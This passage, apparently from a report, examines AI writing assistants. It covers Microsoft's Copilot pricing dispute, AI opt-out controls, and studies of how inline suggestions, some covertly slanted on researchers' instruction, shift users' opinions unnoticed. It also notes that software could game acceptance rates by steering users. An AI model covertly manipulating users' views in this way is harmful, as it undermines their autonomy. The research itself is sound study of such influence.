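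Microsoft apologized in November 2025. According to the Australian law firm Maddocks (2025), it acknowledged that it "fell short of our standards" and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who moved to the Classic plan by the end of the year. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that subscribers who did nothing stayed on the plan with Copilot. The ACCC welcomed the refunds but continued the case because they weren't part of a settlement.

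The ACCC believes that many customers would have chosen the Classic plan if they had known about it. The number who switched after the apology would be more useful evidence than forum comments, because it covers ordinary subscribers spending their own money. It would still be an imperfect measure of how people feel about Copilot, since some would switch to save A$50 even though they had nothing against it, and others who never used it would ignore the email and keep paying the higher price.

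Microsoft has since filed its defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) summarized on 20 July. Microsoft accepts that the emails and the blog post left out the Classic plan. Its main arguments are these:

- A software subscription consists of a stream of new features, and Copilot was one of them, not a separate product that needed the customer's consent.
- The Classic plan was a "retention offer" for people who had already started to cancel. It would receive no further AI updates and would eventually end, so it wasn't an equivalent choice.
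- The emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and a blog post in January 2025 did mention the Classic plans.

Maddocks expects these arguments to be hard to sustain, because Australian courts consider the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary consumer, and an email that presents two choices suggests there isn't a third. The first argument explains why Microsoft added Copilot but not why it left the cheaper plan out of the email. The second is better, since companies often reserve discounts for customers who are about to leave. But a discount usually lowers the price of the same product, whereas the Classic plan let people keep what they already had.

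The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has opened a similar investigation, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 29 July 2026).

### A new label, separate switches or one switch

Disabling Copilot, an option Maddocks dates to January 2025, hides it, but users still pay for it. Only the Classic plan removed both Copilot and its charge. Other controls also differ in what they leave in place.

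| Control | Example | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new label | "Writing tools" in Notepad | The name and the icon | Every function |
| A switch in each program | "Enable Copilot" in Word | The AI tools disappear from that program | AI in other programs, and the price |
| One switch for all AI features | "Block AI enhancements" in Firefox | Current and future generative AI features in the browser | AI in everything outside the browser |

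A new label can make a menu clearer, but it gives the user no control. "Writing tools" describes what Notepad's commands do, while "Copilot" is, in the words of Microsoft's court defence, "an umbrella brand" for many AI features. But "Advanced features" is a worse name than "AI features" for the section with the off switch, because people who want to turn the AI off or are worried about privacy will look for a setting that mentions AI. People worried about privacy also have less reason to suspect that the command behind a pen icon may send text to a server.

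Separate switches suit people who want AI in one program but not another. A person might let Copilot tidy reports in Word but turn off AI in Notepad. However, these choices don't apply to the next program that adds an AI button, so the user has to find another setting.

Mozilla dealt with this in February 2026 by adding an "AI controls" page to the settings of its web browser, Firefox. A single switch blocks the browser's generative AI features, including ones Mozilla adds later, and stops Firefox from promoting them. People can also manage the features one by one, so those who dislike chatbots can still keep web page translation, as many of them would want to. In Gmail, by contrast, people who turn off the AI also lose parcel tracking or flights in the calendar.

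Firefox's AI switch, like Word's, covers only one program, but it also blocks AI features that Mozilla adds later. An equivalent for Windows would have to cover Notepad, File Explorer and Office, and Microsoft would have to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI. Mozilla left the AI features available by default, so people who never open the settings still get them.

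## How inline suggestions change style and opinion

Writers can refuse every inline suggestion, but they still have reason to care what the suggestions contain. Experiments have found that suggestions can change people's wording and the points they make, and sometimes the opinions they report afterwards.

### Shorter and more predictable captions

Most of the phone keyboard experiments had people copy sentences, but Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, let people choose their own words. On a touchscreen, 109 people each wrote captions for 12 photographs. For four photographs the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed none, and for the other four it showed them only when the software rated them fairly likely to be right.

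Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions and 13.9 with suggestions always visible. Arnold and colleagues also counted unexpected words, meaning those the software would not have offered before the writer typed the first letter. These fell from 6.7 per caption to about 5.6.

Some writers may have skipped a word because the keyboard offered the next one. For example, someone who means to type "on a green tennis court" might be offered "tennis" after "a", accept it, and leave out the colour. Of the captions people wrote without suggestions, 69% contained at least one place where the keyboard could have prompted such a skip. Writers may also have settled for "man" when they would otherwise have typed "baseball player".

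Participants liked the suggestions anyway. When they chose the most helpful keyboard for accuracy, detail and speed, they picked the always-on version 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. They also left fewer typos with suggestions and typed faster on average, although fast typists gained less. This speed gain is unusual compared with the copying experiments, perhaps because the software was trained on captions of similar photographs. That training may also have increased their use of stock phrases. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects this large, and their small language model is long out of date.

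### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

What counts as predictable depends on whose writing the software learned from. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people in each country either to write alone or to get inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model.

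| | Average time per piece, alone | Average time per piece, with suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
| American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

Indian and American writers both saved more than a minute per piece, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indian writers relied on the AI more heavily for a similar gain. AI text made up 53% of the average Indian piece and 42% of the average American one.

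Agarwal and colleagues measure benefit by dividing a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions the person accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, the one who accepts two suggestions scores 0.2 and the one who accepts four scores 0.1, even if the AI saved them the same amount of time. The measure also doesn't account for how fast each person would have written alone. They add that Indian writers modified suggestions in more of their pieces (63.5% against 59.4%), but a gap of four points could easily arise by chance among 260 pieces. The times in the table are a better guide, and they show no clear disadvantage for Indian writers.

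The evidence that suggestions changed people's style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to guess a writer's country from a piece of writing. It was right 90.6% of the time for pieces people wrote alone and 83.5% for those they wrote with AI. For the emails, which gave people little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "India" every time would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails.

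These figures show that the two groups became harder to tell apart, but variety of vocabulary is a better guide to which group changed. Without AI, Indian writers repeated words more than Americans did. With AI, their variety rose to the American level, while the Americans' hardly changed. The researchers also compared the meaning and wording of whole pieces. With AI, Indians moved closer to how Americans write without it, and this shift was larger than the Americans' shift towards how Indians write without it, though both were small. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain these shifts, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

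Some changes are easier to see in the text itself. An Indian participant writing alone about the festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, writing with AI, described a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would fit almost any holiday. A participant writing alone about biryani, a spiced rice dish, mentioned the Malabar style of cooking and a date chutney, while someone writing with AI mentioned the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

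GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Most Indian writers ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked. Indians wrote three pieces about sushi with AI and none without it. The share who chose Christmas barely rose, from 3 of 24 people without AI to 5 of 36 with it. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice of subject.

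GPT-4o had no instruction to favour the United States. In a preliminary test, it gave Western suggestions with or without one, but it switched to Indian suggestions once the text supplied an Indian context. The suggestions therefore suited Indian writers least at the start of a piece, when they had typed the least.

These participants hadn't asked for an American style, and a leave request could well go to an Indian manager who expects more formality. Some Indian writers may welcome an American style, for instance when they write to American colleagues.

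### Slanted suggestions and people's opinions

Writers find it harder to judge a suggested argument than a suggested food such as sushi, especially on a subject they haven't thought much about. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people in the US write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without suggestions. The rest saw inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

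People writing with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants still wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the AI. People who finished quickly followed the assistant's slant more closely, but it also affected those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

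In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Jakesch and colleagues report that the favourable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and the critical assistant moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Both effects are small by the usual standards, but they came from one writing task lasting a few minutes.

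Four of the same five researchers also worked on *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the journal Science Advances in March 2026. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The team preregistered both, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
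|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Subject | Standardized testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| AI model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| What the researchers compared | Writing with slanted suggestions, writing alone, and reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing | Each person's opinion after writing and their opinion weeks earlier |
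| Further test | None | Warnings about the slant, before or after writing |

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example of a slanted suggestion. A participant typed "In my view", and the AI continued with the opinion that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions in the first experiment moved nearly half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, compared with those of people who wrote alone. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved one point, say from 3 ("not sure") to 4, and the rest did not move. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, the effect size would be 0.4, roughly double that of the 2023 experiment.

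The second experiment is better evidence that individuals changed their answers, because the researchers knew what each person thought beforehand. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, but only among people who wrote with it.

### Reading arguments and refusing suggestions

Suggestions might change opinions simply because they contain arguments that people hadn't considered. That would be ordinary persuasion, which involves no loss of control. The first experiment used the list of arguments to test this explanation. Reading the list changed people's opinions less than writing with the suggestions did, so information alone doesn't account for the whole effect. The cause remains somewhat uncertain because participants read the list before they began, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they were deciding what to write.

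Williams-Ceci and colleagues think the rest of the effect comes from getting people to write in a more slanted way. Williams-Ceci described three ways this could work, which the experiments weren't designed to separate:

- People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable.
- They may work out what they think partly by looking at what they wrote.
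- The AI's arguments may simply come to mind more easily when the survey asks for an opinion.

The first two explanations work best for people who accepted some of the text. Yet Dolan reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none. Williams-Ceci's own wording, that opinions shifted "even including" these people, is less definite and could mean only that the average still moved when they were counted. Because these participants chose to accept nothing, they may also differ from the people who wrote alone. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the AI accepted less. If the same was true here, a shift among those who accepted nothing would be more impressive, because they would have started further from the AI's position.

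Most participants didn't notice the slant. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who saw AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people noticed the imbalance when the AI contradicted their views, but only 10% did when it agreed with them.

The researchers therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some people beforehand that the suggestions would be biased, and told others right after they finished writing. Neither group's opinions shifted less. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. An experiment of this size could have missed a small reduction, but a notice at the top of the screen clearly isn't an adequate safeguard, because it doesn't show writers which of their thoughts came from the software.

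### How suggestions interrupt planning

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people do and think when such suggestions appear. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant based on GPT-3, and interviewed each person straight afterwards. The interviewer replayed the session, pausing when a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted one, and asked what the person had been thinking. This is more reliable than asking people to remember unaided, although they may still have made up some of their reasons afterwards.

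Writers often paused to work out what to say next, but a suggestion appeared within a second or two and they started reading it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one. Another pointed out that the AI needed one second to produce an idea that would have taken a person longer. One trained writer typed as fast as possible to stop the suggestions from appearing.

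Writers mostly judged a suggestion by whether they agreed with it, which is a lower standard than whether it was the point they wanted to make. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". People also admired the polished sentences, and some took them as a sign of expertise. Two participants came to trust the assistant more as they wrote, and one of them began pressing Tab before finishing the suggestion.

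Writers who accepted a suggestion personalized it by changing a few words or adding an example from their lives. A writer who accepted a sentence about social media connecting people then explained how it had done so for them. The example was personal, but the point it illustrated came from the software. People who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a reply to it, so the AI still influenced what they wrote about.

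These interviews show that an inline suggestion can take over some of a writer's planning, as well as helping with what Flower and Hayes called translating, or putting ideas into words. Gmail's Smart Compose mostly helps with translating when it turns "I will work on T" into "I will work on Thursday", because the writer has already decided what the sentence is for. A suggestion after "In my view" also does some of the planning, because it proposes an opinion along with the words for it.

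Bhat and colleagues checked this account against 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, after removing incomplete or unusual records from the original 1,506. Of the remaining writers, 462 had worked without AI. The sessions came from the same people whose opinions Jakesch and colleagues had measured, so they help explain the earlier result but don't replicate it.

Writers with AI took 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that if these writers had paused only as much as people writing alone, they would have seen suggestions for just 72 seconds, so they probably spent at least 37 extra seconds reading and judging them. As with the suggestion bar on a phone, the amount of typing avoided is a poor measure of the time saved.

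The suggestions also affected what people wrote about. With the critical assistant, for example, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the topics in the suggestions and 14.5% of those in the finished posts. People had written about half of that 14.5% themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds of writing about it. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned a topic, that would raise the share to about 50%.

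That last figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because the software continues what a person has begun, and someone already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying. The comparison between groups is more convincing because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about connections around the world, while people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and loneliness. Those writing alone covered a wider range of topics than either group.

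### Control over each sentence and control over the subject

The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control throughout. One said they had free will and could "always change it", but acknowledged that the post had moved away from their original neutral position. Another pointed to the suggestions they had rejected as evidence that the AI had not influenced them.

The writers could refuse any suggestion, and they rejected sentences that were false or didn't match their experience. So they did have control over each sentence, but they didn't control which ideas the software suggested.

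Suppose a writer would have mentioned two good and two bad things about social media in a post. An assistant suggests only bad things, and the writer accepts three of the suggestions because they are true. The post is now one-sided, even though the writer agrees with every sentence. Checking each suggestion more carefully would not correct this, because the writer would have to notice what the software left out, and the suggestions don't show that.

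Having agency is different from feeling that one has it. Users seem to feel in control because they can reject suggestions, which they can do however one-sided the suggestions are. That feeling may even do harm by making them less careful about what they accept. Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to find out whether a writing tool leaves them in control.

People also don't always use the control they have. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 UK adults could edit AI-written paragraphs until these reflected their political opinions. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most were minor. The AI had worked from their ratings, notes or paragraphs, so many may have been satisfied with the result. Still, the fact that people could edit a text is weak evidence that it matches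 what they would have written themselves.

Influence is sometimes welcome. One of the interviewed writers was glad of help to "kickstart" a thought, as people often are when a friend suggests something to write about. But writers may not know which opinions the software's suggestions favor, as they usually would with a friend, and the software can suggest the same points to millions of people.

Influence also causes a problem for Horvitz's calculation, in which the software tries to guess a goal the user already has. If a suggestion can give people a goal they didn't have, software could raise its acceptance rate by steering them towards what it suggests. A designer looking only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the software had become better at guessing what users already wanted.

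### How far the findings reach

The researchers deliberately gave the suggestions in the opinion experiments a strong slant. In 2023, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued firmly for the other side until the researchers inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant without such instructions may therefore reinforce the opinion a person has already begun to express more often than it reverses it. The greater risk is probably at the beginning of a text, when the software has little to follow, as the suggestions of pizza and Christmas show.

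The suggestions were also long, averaging about 24 words in the first Science Advances experiment, enough for a claim and a reason. Smart Compose usually offers much shorter ones, and a phone keyboard offers single words.

Single-word suggestions can still have some effect, but people resist them when they have strong expectations. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) had 414 people write short stories, some with word suggestions that either followed or contradicted stereotypes, mostly about gender. When the suggestions described a president as a woman, for instance, more people wrote about a female president. But writers overrode suggestions that contradicted a stereotype much more often than those that followed one. Even when every suggestion contradicted the stereotype, stories that followed it remained more common in every scenario. The study measured the stories and not people's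 beliefs, so it doesn't contradict the opinion experiments. It suggests that removing bias from the software, as Google tried to do by blocking gendered pronouns in Gmail, won't remove it from what people write.

The researchers also chose the topics and paid people to write about them. Someone who writes about the death penalty unprompted has probably thought about it and may be harder to influence. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately picked a question on which few people had firm views. The later experiments included more divisive topics and still found a shift, which makes the result more general. However, an average across four topics can hide large differences between them.

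We know least about whether the changes last. Participants gave their opinions shortly after writing, when they could easily remember their essays, and some may have wanted to sound consistent. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was "likely transient". Naaman told Science News that changing the result of an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania, but a shift that fades within a day would have to happen very close to the vote to affect the result. But people use writing assistants every day, and repeated small shifts might add up. To find out, researchers would need more than one session per person. They would have to give people the same slanted assistant for several weeks and ask for their opinions again a month after taking it away.

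The three studies of slanted suggestions share data and methods, and Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all of them. The two Science Advances experiments are a useful check on the 2023 result because they used new participants, topics and models. A replication by an unconnected team, ideally with a current model, would be a stronger check. Newer models may produce more persuasive suggestions, but they may also predict more accurately what a writer is trying to say.

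### Later, fewer or requested suggestions

Since warnings failed, changing when and where suggestions appear may be more promising. Bhat and colleagues propose showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or the argument would appear less often and in a sidebar. They also recommend offering alternatives, because a single polished sentence at the cursor feels like the default. They haven't tested these designs, and the alternatives would have to differ in substance, since three phrasings of the same argument would give the writer more to read without offering a different argument.

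The caption experiment gives a reason for caution about simply showing fewer suggestions. When the keyboard showed only high-confidence suggestions, people used fewer of the predictable words than when suggestions were always visible. But their captions weren't any longer, at 13.4 words, and contained about as few unexpected words (5.8 against 5.6). High confidence also isn't the right test for opinions, because software can rate a common argument as very likely to come next.

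A better test might be how much the writer has already decided. The software could finish a name, a date or a familiar phrase, but suggest nothing after "I think" or "the main reason is". Writers would sometimes miss a suggestion they wanted and spend a few more seconds typing. The rule would rarely apply in emails about meeting rooms, so most of the convenience would remain.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest asking users for writing samples or some information about themselves, so that the software doesn't assume they are American. That might restore details such as the Malabar cooking and the date chutney. It would do less to prevent shifts in opinion, since an assistant that has learned a person's views may only suggest text that repeats them. Adding a step before acceptance, such as the written justification that *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tests with students, makes people examine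 the suggestion, but the suggestion still introduces the subject.

An AI command doesn't interrupt the writer, because nothing appears until the writer asks. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. Writers can use an AI command this way, but they can also ask it for ideas before writing anything.

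## Over-reliance and missed errors

The slanted suggestions about social media were mostly statements that a reasonable person could agree with. Software also gets things plainly wrong, for example by putting the wrong date in an email. People who warn against relying too much on AI often run together three claims about what happens then:

- People accept wrong output.
- People stop looking for errors that the software hasn't flagged.
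- People lose a skill, or never gain it, because the software does the work.

Accepting wrong suggestions, missing errors the software doesn't flag, and losing skill can each happen without the others. Someone who checks every AI draft carefully may still get worse at writing their own. A good speller may miss a typo because it has no red line under it, without having accepted any suggestion.

### Counting accepted errors

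To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. They can then calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected / right suggestions shown

Suppose three people each see the same 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The counts are invented.

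| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 10% | 56% |

Ana and Ben accepted suggestions at the same rate, but Ana judged every suggestion correctly and Ben missed nine errors. A company that records only clicks would think Carla was the most cautious of the three, even though she caught none of the errors.

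The over-reliance rate has a weakness too, because some people who accept a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe studies that deal with this by asking for an answer before and after people see the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often people switch. If the answer is a number, they can calculate the "weight of advice":

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

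The weight people give to advice can be measured by how far they move from their first answer toward the AI's. Someone who expects a job to take 10 hours, sees an AI estimate of 20 and settles on 15 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure doesn't suit inline suggestions, which often appear before the writer has a first answer. Researchers can instead randomly assign people to work with or without the software and compare the errors in the finished texts, which would also show whether people would have done better without it.

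### Wrong plans and drafts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in longer AI output. They had 214 people in the UK and US review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as reorganizing council minutes and summarizing a news article. For each task, participants saw a plan of the steps the AI would take and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, another left out an essential step, and the third included irrelevant steps.

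Participants rated how ready the output was, did an exercise that varied by group, rated the output again and wrote feedback. Ghosh and colleagues counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it found no fault with output that had none.

| Group | Exercise before the final rating | People | Rank for accuracy | Accuracy in the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clicked "Proceed" | 60 | 3 | 52% |
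| Assumptions | Chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed | 45 | 1 | 33% |
| WhatIf | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed | 50 | 4 | 58% |
| Both | Did both exercises | 59 | 2 | 42% |

The Assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and had the lowest rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. But the only statistically significant differences were between this group and the WhatIf group, in accuracy and over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively, but in these direct comparisons no exercise did significantly better than clicking "Proceed".

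The last column of the table comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks and between people, and it reverses the order of the groups. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe it as consistent with the direct comparisons. Most likely, the model predicts wrong answers instead of right ones. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives 67% for Assumptions, 58% for Both, 48% for None and 42% for WhatIf, which restores the original order. The model also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, although they did worse on them in the raw data.

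If that explanation is right, the Assumptions exercise may have helped more than the direct comparisons suggest. But the paper reports two tests of the adjusted gap between Assumptions and None, and the gap is clearly significant in one and not close to significant in the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the exercise is better than no exercise.

Participants knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, so they probably looked harder for faults than someone clearing an inbox would. They also reviewed output from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but we can't infer from that whether people would notice the remaining ones.

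### Making people think before they accept

The exercises are examples of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a decision before they can go ahead with it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For instance, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which forcing people to think about the AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Explanations can even increase over-reliance, because people may take the mere presence of one as a sign that the AI is competent. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

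Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who tried the exercises. One said that the WhatIf questions "interrupted my thought process", and another found the Assumptions exercise "more annoying than helpful". In the main experiment, people rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance, so asking users which safeguard they find helpful is a poor way to choose one.

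The inconvenience may still be worthwhile if errors have serious consequences. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error, and a question that takes 20 seconds to answer raises the share of errors people catch from 40% to 60%. Over 100 drafts, people would spend 2,000 seconds answering questions and catch two more errors, which is about 17 minutes per additional error. Spending that long to catch an error is reasonable for a contract but not for a lunch invitation.

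Most inline suggestions save too little time to justify asking the user a question about them. If a suggestion saves 2 seconds of typing, answering almost any question about it takes longer than typing the words. Inline completion therefore needs safeguards that take none of the user's time, such as not suggesting an amount or date that appears nowhere in the conversation.

### Text that resembles the suggestion

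Researchers can't easily count the errors people accept from suggestions in ordinary writing, because much of the text is neither right nor wrong. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried measuring how closely people's writing resembled an AI suggestion.

In one study, 47 people read an O. Henry short story in which a man waits for an old friend. Each person did two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The analytical task was to judge whether the man was wise to wait, and the AI suggestion for it was a complete answer. The creative task was to rewrite the final scene from the friend's point of view, and the AI suggestion for it was only an outline.

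People writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the texts people wrote without AI with the suggestion those people had never seen. The table combines both tasks.

| What the measure compares | Similarity without AI | Similarity with AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words used | 0.093 | 0.108 | Borderline |
| Words and their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 | Yes |
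| Overall meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | No |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | Yes |

The increases were mostly in the analytical task. In the creative task, only the similarity in tone rose significantly. This may be because an outline influences writers less than a complete answer does, but the difference between the tasks could also explain it.

Similarity doesn't show whether the writer was right to use the suggestion. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so there were no planted errors for anyone to accept. Despite the paper's title, they say they measured "adoption", not over-reliance.

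Word overlap with an AI suggestion can be a poor guide to whether a writer accepted its errors. The measure divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Suppose the AI suggests "The meeting moved to Thursday", but the meeting is on Tuesday. A writer who changes only the day shares four of six words with the suggestion and scores 0.67. Another who writes "We now meet on Thursday" shares one of nine and scores 0.11. By this measure, the first writer looks far more reliant on the AI, even though only the second accepted the error.

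Welzel and Vincent also built an editor that shows writers these scores as bars while they type, and tried it with four students. One tried to make the bars "go lower". Another noticed that they could rely on the AI more. The scores may help people who want to sound like themselves, but a writer can lower them by paraphrasing a false statement without correcting it.

### Errors with no red line

None of these measures covers errors that the software misses, because those errors produce no suggestion to accept or reject. A 2005 experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues did examine them. The software was much weaker than today's, but the experiment separates the effects of a checker unusually clearly.

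The researchers had 65 university students edit a business letter in Word 2003, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and others with it off. The letter contained five examples of each of the following:

- real errors that the checker flagged;
- correct passages that it flagged by mistake;
- real errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

The checker helped with the errors it flagged. Students with weaker verbal scores on university entrance tests gained the most and caught up with the stronger students.

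The mistaken flags made both groups perform worse because students changed correct text. Strong verbal skills did not clearly protect them from this. In one example, Word flagged "Multiple regression was run", which describes a single statistical analysis. Accepting "regressions" made Word flag "was", and accepting "were" produced a grammatical sentence that wrongly described several analyses.

Without the checker, students with strong verbal skills found many more of the errors it doesn't flag than weaker students did. With the checker on, similarly skilled students left nearly twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker students.

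The researchers thought the students trusted the checker and stopped looking for errors themselves. That is plausible, but they didn't measure where students looked or what they were thinking. Dealing with ten flagged passages may also have left students with less attention for the rest of the letter.

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported on an earlier version of the 2005 experiment, in which students with strong verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it. Both versions included 33 undergraduates, probably the same ones, so the newspaper's figures don't independently confirm the 2005 result.

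Today's checkers miss fewer errors, so people have fewer to find but may also have less reason to look. Excel's date conversion is a harder case because the software introduces the error itself and doesn't mark it.

### Learning to program with an assistant

A person who misses an error in one letter may still be able to spot it, so researchers studying skill have to take the software away and test what people can do alone. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

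All the participants already knew Python, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who used AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research through its fellowship programme. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

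The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found large differences in how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
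|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

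People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as people without it, or better. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have scored well because they were keener to learn.

Random assignment makes the overall gap more convincing. But participants took the quiz right after a single session, and the researchers had paid them a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. People who expected to use Trio at work might have taken more care to learn it. The experiment also shows people failing to gain a new skill rather than losing one they already had.

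### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is better known and more often cited as evidence of decline. In the study, 54 people wrote essays while sensors on the scalp recorded electrical activity in their brains. For three sessions, one group of 18 used a chatbot, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped, so that chatbot users wrote alone and people who had written alone used the chatbot.

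The chatbot group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, and felt the least ownership of their essays. PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing* reports that 83% of them (15 of 18) failed to quote accurately from an essay they had just written, compared with 11% (2 of 18) in each of the other groups. When chatbot users later wrote alone, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start.

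Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several objections:

- The sample was small. They calculate that the design needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without explaining clearly how they corrected for running so many. Some would look significant by chance.
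- The paper gives the quoting result for the fourth session in opposite directions in two places.
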